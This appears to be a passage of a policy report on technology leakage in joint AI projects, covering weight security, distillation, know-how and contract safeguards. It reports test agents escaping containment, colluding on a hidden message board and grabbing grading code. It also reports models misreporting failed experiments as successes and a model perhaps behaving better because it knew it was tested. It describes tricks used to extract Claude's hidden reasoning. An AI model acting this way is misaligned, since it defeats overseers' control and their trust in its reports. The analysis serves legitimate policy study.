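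The protection is also weaker against a partner that hosts the servers than against a distant hacker, because the host can open them whenever it likes. In the TEE.fail attack of 2025, which requires opening the server, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company attached a device costing under $1,000 to the server's memory and extracted the secret keys that attestation relies on. The protection makes it harder for an ordinary administrator to copy the weights secretly, but a government that controls the building could probably do it.

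Keeping all the weights at one well-guarded site would avoid most of these problems, but partners have a reason to refuse. The US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models for part of June 2026 (Winter-Levy 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*), and a country that joins a project to avoid such a cut-off will want a copy of the weights on its own soil.

### Security levels since 2024

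In a 2024 report for the American research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels for model weights, each based on the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop. Security level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, SL2 stops professionals looking for easy targets, SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 stops routine operations by leading state agencies, and SL5 stops top-priority operations by the most capable states. The report covers 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

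The report gave companies a common scale, but only preliminary benchmarks for meeting each level. In May 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of detailed requirements for the highest level, SL5. The standard is based on the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. Its 43 controls, grouped in ten families, concentrate on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to plan. The aim is to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force behind the standard has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI laboratories, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

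The standard requires a physical cap on how fast data can leave the enclosure that holds the weights. If the cap were one megabit per second, the terabyte that took 13 minutes to copy would take about three months. That rate could still stream text to about 600 users at once, which would be enough for a research laboratory. A service with a million users at once would need more than a thousand times the capacity, and a thief could hide a copy much more easily in that much traffic.

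Developers publish little about which level they meet. When Anthropic strengthened its protection for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including limits on outgoing data, but did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or the most determined state attackers. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels to set targets for models with particular abilities, but this does not show that it has met them. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach the top level, which suggests that the leading companies are not yet close to it.

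A partnership has these gaps and adds others. If three partners each hold the weights, the weights are only as safe as the worst-guarded site. RAND's levels also rank attackers by their resources, but a partner's staff already have valid passes. Yoshitaka Sugita, for example, had access to the Yokkaichi factory when he copied Toshiba's files. A government that sends engineers to a joint laboratory may be both a partner and, by RAND's measure, a top-level attacker.

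Even so, weights are easier to guard than the methods used to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extends the five levels to research secrets, notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

### Copying ability through a model's answers

Distillation can leak a model's capabilities without access to its weights. The distiller sends prompts, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems, to a stronger model, the "teacher", and keeps the good answers. It then trains its own model, the "student", to predict those answers token by token, as a model learns from any other text. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

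A developer that owns the teacher model can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. An outsider normally gets only the text, which makes the reasoning the teacher writes out before it answers especially valuable. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, considers answers very hard to train on without that reasoning (Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*).

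Anthropic therefore hides Claude's raw reasoning and returns a coded reference to it, which its servers can look up later in the conversation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot got round this by saving the reference, starting a new session and asking Claude to turn the reference back into the full text. Another developer sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, and the developer built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

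### The accusations of 2026 and the replies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude 16 million requests and collect the answers. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the three companies used resellers that run large numbers of fake accounts. Google and OpenAI made similar accusations that month.

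On 23 April the White House released a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of such entities and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

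In June Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks, through some 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report named seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers for some of them:

| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July |
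| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | – |

These are Anthropic's own counts, and Anthropic sells the product it says the others copied. The counts cover different periods, and not all of them represent training data. According to the September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers that had logged their customers' conversations.

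The resellers serve many people besides the AI companies. According to Uren (2026), *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, their customers include students, professors and hobbyists, who pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price. The resellers fund these discounts partly by selling the logs. Uren doubts that US action can do much against such a profitable market and thinks only an outright ban on foreign access would have worked.

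The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies named six companies, called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development and said the Chinese government probably knew of it.

Some of the advisory's details cannot be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its models R1 and V3. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until that September. R1 had come out in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek updated several times. The error is a reason to be careful with the agencies' claims about which model was distilled from which, but it does not show that the campaigns never happened, since Anthropic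 describes them from its own records.

China rejected the accusations. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to ABC News' request for comment. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry is right that the technique is common, as Anthropic's February post acknowledges. But the American complaint is about false identities, stolen payment details and broken terms of use, which the ministries' replies did not address.

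### How much ability carries over

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) estimated, with little confidence, that distillation could let a company reach a given level of ability with several times less computing power. Epoch did not expect this to make up for the tenfold gap in computing power between the leading American companies and many Chinese ones. Part of its evidence came from DeepSeek, which had distilled R1 into smaller versions of Alibaba's open Qwen models. A small model can learn a good deal from a stronger one, but its size limits how much. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5%, the distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

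Epoch AI estimated that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Lambert puts a typical dataset for this stage at around a million prompts. Most of the campaigns Anthropic described therefore collected more than enough data to be useful.

Lambert doubts that much came of it. He thinks distillation mostly helps at the start of post-training, the training that follows the main run, when a company moves into a domain where its model is weak. A long process of reinforcement learning comes next, and as that process grows, copying accounts for a smaller share of the final ability. The strongest model is also not always the best one to copy.

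Lambert and the US agencies disagree about Kimi K3. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect, because the dates are too close together. The timing supports him, since Fable 5 had been out for only five weeks when Moonshot announced K3, and for part of that time foreigners could not legally use it. Anthropic's report also says that most of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus, an older and weaker family of models, so K3 may still have gained a lot from Opus. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants a tougher response to China, puts Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158 on an index that combines more than 50 tests. It warns that scores alone cannot show how much is due to Chinese engineering and how much to copying.

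*China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that even Kratsios, who wrote the White House memo, said distillers do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models. The evidence is consistent with distillation saving a lot of time and money for companies that already have good researchers and plenty of chips. Like the train builders, these companies needed absorptive capacity to gain much.

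More worrying for safety, Anthropic found in its own experiments that a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either. General reasoning carried over to the distilled model, but the safeguards that make Claude refuse such tasks did not. Anthropic has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge how large the effect is, and the result suits its argument for tighter controls. It is plausible, though, because someone distilling a model collects useful answers and has no reason to keep refusals.

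Distillation can pass unsafe behavior from one model to another. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes distilling a model that tended to delete things into a student model of the same size. The student chose deletion 35.5% of the time, against 1.2% for the baseline. The rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but every run was above the baseline. A partner that trains its models on a joint project's outputs could pick up faults that nobody in the project has noticed.

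### Defences, and a partner who is already inside

Developers look for signs of distillation, such as thousands of similar prompts from linked accounts. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, and blocks new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation to trick the model into revealing the full reasoning. The US agencies suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, but this would also give worse answers to honest customers flagged by mistake. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes these defences as early-stage, partly because researchers have tested them too little against distillers who adapt.

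Anthropic's safeguards do seem to have protected one ability, Fable's hacking skills. Zhipu tried to copy them, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and gave up on that model. Its researchers then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

All these measures are designed for cases where the distiller is a customer. A partner in a joint project would not need fake accounts, and its heavy, repetitive use of the model would look like ordinary work. The developer also could not easily hide the model's reasoning from the partner's engineers, who would have to read it to find out why the model makes mistakes.

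## Training know-how and safety practices in AI

A partner that copies a model's weights or answers gets something close to the current model. Engineers who have worked on a model for a year can help build the next one, because they have learned how its developers train models. They will also have picked up the developers' habits, good and bad, of testing and containing models.

### What an AI company keeps secret

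Researchers call a method that gets the same ability out of less computing power a compute multiplier. If a better mix of training data halves the computing power a developer needs, it is a multiplier of 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's ability as depending on a product:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

Ten improvements that each make training 1.1 times as efficient together make it 2.6 times as efficient (1.1¹⁰), so a developer that knows all ten can do with 10²⁵ operations what a rival without them needs 2.6 × 10²⁵ to do. The improvements may concern the training data, how fast the weights are adjusted, how calculations are divided among chips, or the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning. Together with records of what failed, they make up most of a company's algorithmic secrets.

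On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that AI companies normally keep private. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) charts the loss of Anthropic's models after pretraining, the main training run. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published OpenAI's figures in November. The fullest account of Kaplan's post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that he attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data use so much of it.

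The same post compares OpenAI's older models by their pretraining loss and by their score on an index that Anthropic computes from many tests:

| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 scored far above GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and o3 beat GPT-4.5, which predicted text much better. The difference came mainly from large-scale reinforcement learning. A partner who had copied only OpenAI's pretraining methods would have missed what made o1 and o3 good.

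Kaplan's compute figure changes the outlook for EFAI and its planned 100 million GPU hours a year. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training:

10⁸ hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

That would cover a training run as large as those behind most of this year's Claude models but leave little for experiments. If Kaplan is right, EFAI will lack know-how more than chips, and the quickest way to get know-how is to hire people who already have it.

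### How long a secret keeps its value

Other developers eventually find the same methods or equally good ones. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given ability had fallen about threefold a year since 2012. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from an American AI safety institute, puts the fall at 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025, including gains made after pretraining. From such a rate one can estimate how soon the rest of the field will match a secret:

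time to match = ln(multiplier) ÷ ln(yearly fall in compute needed)

The advantage from a multiplier of 2 lasts nearly eight months if the compute needed falls threefold a year, three months if it falls sixteenfold and two months if it falls sixtyfold. The calculation is crude because some of the followers' progress comes from hiring and distillation, which a company might prevent. Even so, a stolen list of methods would probably be out of date within a year. A place in a joint laboratory is worth more because it keeps supplying new methods.

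Some methods also help only developers with a lot of computing power. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91% of the efficiency gains it estimates to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the move from LSTMs, an older design that processes text word by word, to the Transformer. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published the new balance in 2022, so anyone could learn the most valuable methods of the past decade without a leak.

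*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect of scale with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each token, might be a multiplier of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A partner with few chips would gain almost nothing from learning this. But it would never have discovered from its own small experiments that the method was worth having, so if it later obtained more chips, the gain from having been told could be large.

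Low compute figures weaken proposals to publish algorithms and rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. In a LessWrong comment, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that such a plan only works if nobody outside the monitored clusters has enough chips to use the algorithms. Another commenter replied that Anthropic had written "most" and that its strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. That is fair, but a model just behind the strongest may still be dangerous.

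### Whether a model can find the methods itself

If a model could invent good training methods on request, anyone who stole its weights would get the know-how as well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each and no internet access. Each model had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. The benchmark for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

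Sol reached 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. After the researchers corrected for the slowdown, the figure was 15%, and Sol seemed to have reached that by copying older methods. Fable 5 produced no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until a run scored better by chance, and both reported their results as successes.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, yet no model matched the original. GPT-6 Astra scored best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. These results are good evidence that much of the know-how lies in carrying out a method, so a partner who leaves with a description of one may still need someone who has made it work.

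The test used a single method, and models have improved since the researchers began it. Evidence also suggests that AI already speeds up research when people direct it. The independent evaluator METR studied Anthropic from the inside this autumn and, by Cotra's account, found that the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic probably gave its researchers more chips at the same time. On either estimate, a partner that could use a developer's unreleased models for its own research would do that research faster, as well as gaining a product.

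### How know-how would move in a joint laboratory

The training code contains working implementations of the methods. Engineers can also look up in its history which settings an earlier run used and why they were changed. The partners could keep a few components sealed, but engineers diagnosing a failing run need to read most of the rest.

Failed experiments are at least as valuable. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which researchers and computing power combine to produce progress:

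progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

By this formula, a laboratory with as many researchers as its rival but a tenth of the compute would advance only 35% as fast (10^−0.45). A record of the rival's past experiments makes up for some of the missing compute, since the laboratory doesn't have to repeat them. Such knowledge is also very easy to pass on. An engineer who mentions over lunch that a promising idea stops working in large models may save a colleague weeks of computing time, without any security system detecting the remark.

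People also take what they know to new employers. In 2020 Kaplan and others working with OpenAI published an influential rule for how large a model should be. The next year he and several OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic. Shared laboratories also train people who later join or found rivals. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft set up in China in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the Microsoft laboratory invented residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper models, and published the method openly.

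California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor. To stop its know-how from leaving, a company there has to show that someone took a trade secret. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining confidential material, including source code for its chatbot Grok, through former xAI employees. One of them, Xuechen Li, had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed one version of the suit in February 2026 and the last one on 15 June, and did not allow xAI to try again. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets or that his presentation contained any, according to *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

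xAI's case against OpenAI ended before trial, so the ruling does not establish that no information left xAI. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had failed to allege plausibly that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its information. That is hard for a former employer to do, because it can't see inside its competitor. Prosecutors have a stronger case when someone has copied files. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied documents about Google's AI data centres to a personal account while working on a company of his own in China. As with the chip makers, the law can do little about what employees remember, although it punishes copying.

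Fear of losing know-how also limits what outsiders can learn about safety. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence missing, but readers have to take the reasoning on trust. Partners who hid their best methods from each other would also have to take each other's safety reasoning on trust.

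### Whose rules apply

Partners in a joint project would each bring their own safety practices and would have to decide which to follow. Testing is the easiest to combine, because they can run everyone's tests and the only drawback is the extra time. Containment is harder, because one badly configured site is enough for an intruder to break in or a misbehaving model to escape.

Release may be the hardest decision. If every partner has the right to publish the shared model, the least careful partner decides for all of them. Suppose seven partners each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to release, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one releases it is about 30% (1 − 0.95⁷). Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Requiring everyone's consent avoids it, but also lets one partner block a release for commercial reasons.

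If the strictest partner's standards always applied, partners who found them too slow could do their riskier work at home, using what they learned in the joint laboratory. If the host's standards applied, every partner would have a reason to put difficult experiments in the most permissive country. The partners could leave the decision to a reviewer with no stake in the schedule. China's railway ministry approved its own signalling instead of doing this before the Wenzhou collision.

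Companies that share a safety aim can still disagree about how to achieve it. Pachocki, of OpenAI, wants laboratories to adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and to cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, of Anthropic, also worries that AI will start improving itself without human oversight. But he objects that a cap on pretraining would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable, and that developers would respond with more reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model bad behaviour. OpenAI is more concerned that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so nobody can monitor it. If the two companies shared a project, they would disagree about when to stop training.

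### Containment failures in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR's investigators concluded in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, a few agents also got into its research computers, changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code.

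Anthropic disclosed four comparable incidents between July and September. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they were doing. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

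OpenAI has changed considerably since then, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after another model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the company uses its strongest models to keep looking for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI also requires a written argument, with evidence, that a model is safe, and a review before the model passes from researchers to other staff and then to the public.

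Anthropic's announced changes are less specific to containment. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed pretraining of the next frontier model by at least six weeks to make time for weight security and alignment work, 机器之心 reported. The company also plans to host outside evaluators from several organisations in its offices and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators are to verify safety practices and report incidents, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Kaplan links some of the recent incidents to faulty reinforcement learning tasks, which suggests that changes to training are part of the remedy.

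A partner that had copied either company's test set-up in the spring would have copied its weaknesses. Four of the most experienced developers made similar mistakes, so the fault probably lay in the industry's usual way of running such tests. In a joint project, a badly contained agent on a shared cluster could also harm another partner, whose system may be the first outside one it can reach. Sharing has a benefit too, because a partner that had heard in July exactly what went wrong at OpenAI could have checked its own connections that week.

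### Which safety work rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues ask how far rivals such as the United States and China could work together on AI safety research. They identify four risks. The research could advance AI capabilities everywhere, or advance the rival's more than one's own. It could expose other sensitive information, such as the weak points of a power grid simulated in a cyberattack test. And the rival could use the collaboration for sabotage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

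They then judge four kinds of work against these risks:

| Area of work | More capable AI everywhere | Help to the rival | Exposure of other secrets | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
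| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. The parties can agree beforehand what each will reveal, so verification need not expose how to build a better model. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting weights, and they mostly contain common knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues add that partners may find it easier to agree on outcomes than on methods. For example, two laboratories could promise to be able to halt any training job within a minute without showing each other how.

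Evaluations are riskier to share because a good test of a dangerous ability must get the model to perform at its best, and the methods for doing so can also make models more useful. For example, researchers found that telling a model to think step by step improved its answers to many kinds of question, and developers then built that into their products. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are even more sensitive, because the questions may contain expert knowledge and a malicious developer could train a model to score higher.

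These ratings are researchers' considered opinions and are not based on measurements. The researchers wrote in April 2025, before the containment failures, and looked for danger mainly in the rival's staff. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, and they did it during a test, so joint testing probably deserves a higher harm rating than it got. The table also does not cover joint laboratories, where partners see each other's training code, unlike rivals who only agree on an incident form.

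### Precedents for sharing a safeguard without the weapon

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans were safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not fire a missile. Bucknall and colleagues note that sharing the designs worked because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the warheads. Later locks were more closely built into the weapon. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had helped Pakistan guard its arsenal after 2001 but decided it could not legally share the locks. The Pakistanis suspected that American devices might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons.

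Verification also has a good record. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members flew unarmed planes over each other's territory, using sensors limited to an agreed resolution that could show a tank division but not every detail of a base. An AI equivalent might let an inspector see how many chips a data centre is running but not what program they run.

Starting in 1994, American and Chinese weapons scientists worked together on storing and tracking nuclear material. They kept mostly to procedures and general techniques and avoided weapon designs. The exchange ended in 1999, after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. A political dispute can end a useful safety programme even when the programme itself has not leaked secrets.

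The closest parallel in software is encryption. In 1997 the US standards agency, NIST, invited cryptographers from any country to propose a new cipher and published the candidates so that others could attack them. It chose a Belgian design, now called the Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects bank transfers and phones around the world. But open review does not always prevent sabotage. NIST and the international standards body ISO both adopted a random-number generator promoted by the US National Security Agency (NSA), and documents published in 2013 strongly suggested that the NSA had built in a backdoor. Two Microsoft researchers had pointed out the weakness in 2007, which was possible only because the design was public. Bucknall and colleagues recommend the same openness for jointly built verification tools, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.

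### Safety research that also improves models

The standard objection to sharing safety work is that much of it also makes models more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Researchers developed the method partly to make models do what people intend, but it also turned text predictors into assistants that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use.

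Kaplan's figures also suggest that stronger pretrained models learn good behaviour more reliably. Anthropic rated four recent models for misbehaviour in automated audits, where a lower score is better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, built on the strongest pretrained model, scored 2.67. If the pattern holds, one way to make a partner's model safer is to teach the partner better pretraining, which is the know-how that developers most want to protect. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognising that it was in a test, so it may have behaved better only because it was being tested.

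How much the objection matters depends on what the partner already knows. Any serious AI company can read about training models with human feedback in published papers, so teaching it now gives away little. Sharing a new training method that makes models both more honest and more capable would give away more, so rivals will probably keep such methods to themselves. Safety practices such as isolating a test network or halting a runaway job are the easiest to share because they don't improve a model's scores. But a partner may not adopt them, since they take time and, as GM's experience at NUMMI suggests, a routine rarely lasts in an organisation that does not support it.

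Even containment can help a developer go faster, because a laboratory that trusts its containment may train and use models it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues count such effects among the risks, since safety advances can make a system easier to deploy. Better containment is still an improvement if a partner was going to build the model anyway, but it could remove the only reason to wait for a partner that was holding back because it had none.

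## Which contractual safeguards have worked

Companies that build something together usually want to share only part of what they know. They can write the limit into a contract, which works if the partner keeps its word or if someone notices when it doesn't. They can also arrange the work so that the partner never has access to the parts it isn't meant to have. Most joint projects do some of each, and several of the worst leaks happened under contracts that forbade them.

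### Promises, and what it takes to enforce them

A confidentiality clause names the information a partner must keep secret, the staff who may see it and how long the duty lasts. To enforce it, the owner has to discover that someone has its secret without permission and show that it came from the project, since the other side will say its own engineers worked it out. Micron could show this in Kenny Wang's case because it had a record of his downloads.

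Some technology contracts also contain a residuals clause, which lets engineers use anything they remember without notes. Companies accept it because they can't control what engineers remember and want to avoid lawsuits over their ideas. Much of the value in AI training lies in knowing which experiments failed, so a residuals clause would give away most of what the confidentiality clause protects.

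An owner can enforce field-of-use and territory clauses only if it can see where the product ends up and recognise its own technology inside. Kawasaki could see Chinese trains on offer abroad but not what was in them. Governments have had similar trouble enforcing limits to "peaceful" use. India's 1974 nuclear test relied on facilities and materials that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful use, as McGoldrick (2011) notes in *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology*, a Harvard report that the French nuclear company Areva partly funded. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. A clause limiting an AI model to civilian use would be even harder to enforce, because the owner could not see what a partner did with the model on the partner's own servers.

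A contract can let each partner own what its own staff invent, give the partners joint ownership of everything, or divide the results by subject, regardless of who had the idea. Division by subject is the easiest to apply later, because nobody has to reconstruct who thought of what. Under joint ownership, US law lets each co-owner of a patent use and license it without asking the others, unless the contract forbids this. Under any of these arrangements, people keep the knowledge they have gained, as the dispute between IBM and GlobalFoundries showed.

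Limits on hiring are easy to monitor, since people announce their new jobs, but they are harder to enforce, and not only in California. In Europe, agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff can breach competition law. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that included such an agreement. A promise that covers only the people on a joint project, and only for its duration, is more likely to survive a legal challenge. But it would not bind outsiders such as SK Hynix, which hired Sugita from SanDisk and was not a party to the contract between SanDisk and Toshiba.

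An audit clause gives a partner the right to inspect the other's records and premises. The clause is of little use unless it covers subcontractors and records that the audited side can't edit. Arbitration sends a dispute to private judges, whose rulings courts in more than 170 countries will enforce under a 1958 treaty. Arbitration also keeps secrets out of open court, and some arbitration bodies can issue an emergency order within about two weeks. But arbitrators can't search a building as the police can, so a partner has to gather most of the evidence itself, and an order to stop comes too late if someone has already copied the file.

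All these clauses work partly by threat. A partner that cares only about money will keep its promise if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking it:

expected penalty = chance of being caught × payment ÷ (1 + interest rate)^(years until payment)

SK Hynix paid Toshiba $278 million about six years after Sugita changed jobs. Suppose a company in its position had put the chance of being caught at 30% and used an interest rate of 10%:

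0.3 × $278 million ÷ 1.1⁶ ≈ $47 million

A partner would have profited from taking any secret worth more than $47 million. The sum also leaves out harm to people outside the contract. If a leaked model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the partner won't factor in the hospital's losses unless a court makes it pay for them.

Stronger legal protection makes companies more willing to share technology. *Do Stronger Intellectual Property Rights Increase International Technology Transfer?* (Lee Branstetter, Raymond Fisman and Fritz Foley, 2006) examines 16 countries, including Japan, China and Brazil, that strengthened their patent laws between 1982 and 1999. It uses US government surveys to compare the royalties that American companies' foreign subsidiaries paid their parents for technology before and after each reform. Payments rose after the reforms, and the increase was concentrated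 among subsidiaries whose parents had relied heavily on patents beforehand, whose payments rose by more than 30%.

Royalties could have risen only because the same technology became more expensive. But the subsidiaries also spent more on their own research, and foreigners applied for more patents in the reforming countries, so companies probably did transfer more technology. The finding applies only partly to AI, because AI developers rely more on secrecy than on patents, and a company has far more control over a subsidiary than over a partner. Still, stronger protection seems likely to make AI developers share more, so a contract that makes each leak less likely can also increase the amount that could leak.

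### Arrangements that make a breach difficult

When a company supplies its technology as a black box, it has little to monitor except whether someone has opened the box. Splitting the tasks gives each partner a part that is of limited use without the others, but the owner must still notice if a partner starts building the missing part itself. Separate sites and staff keep secrets out of sight, and badge records show who went where. Managers must also be willing to refuse when the project is late and an engineer from the other company asks for a quick look at restricted work.

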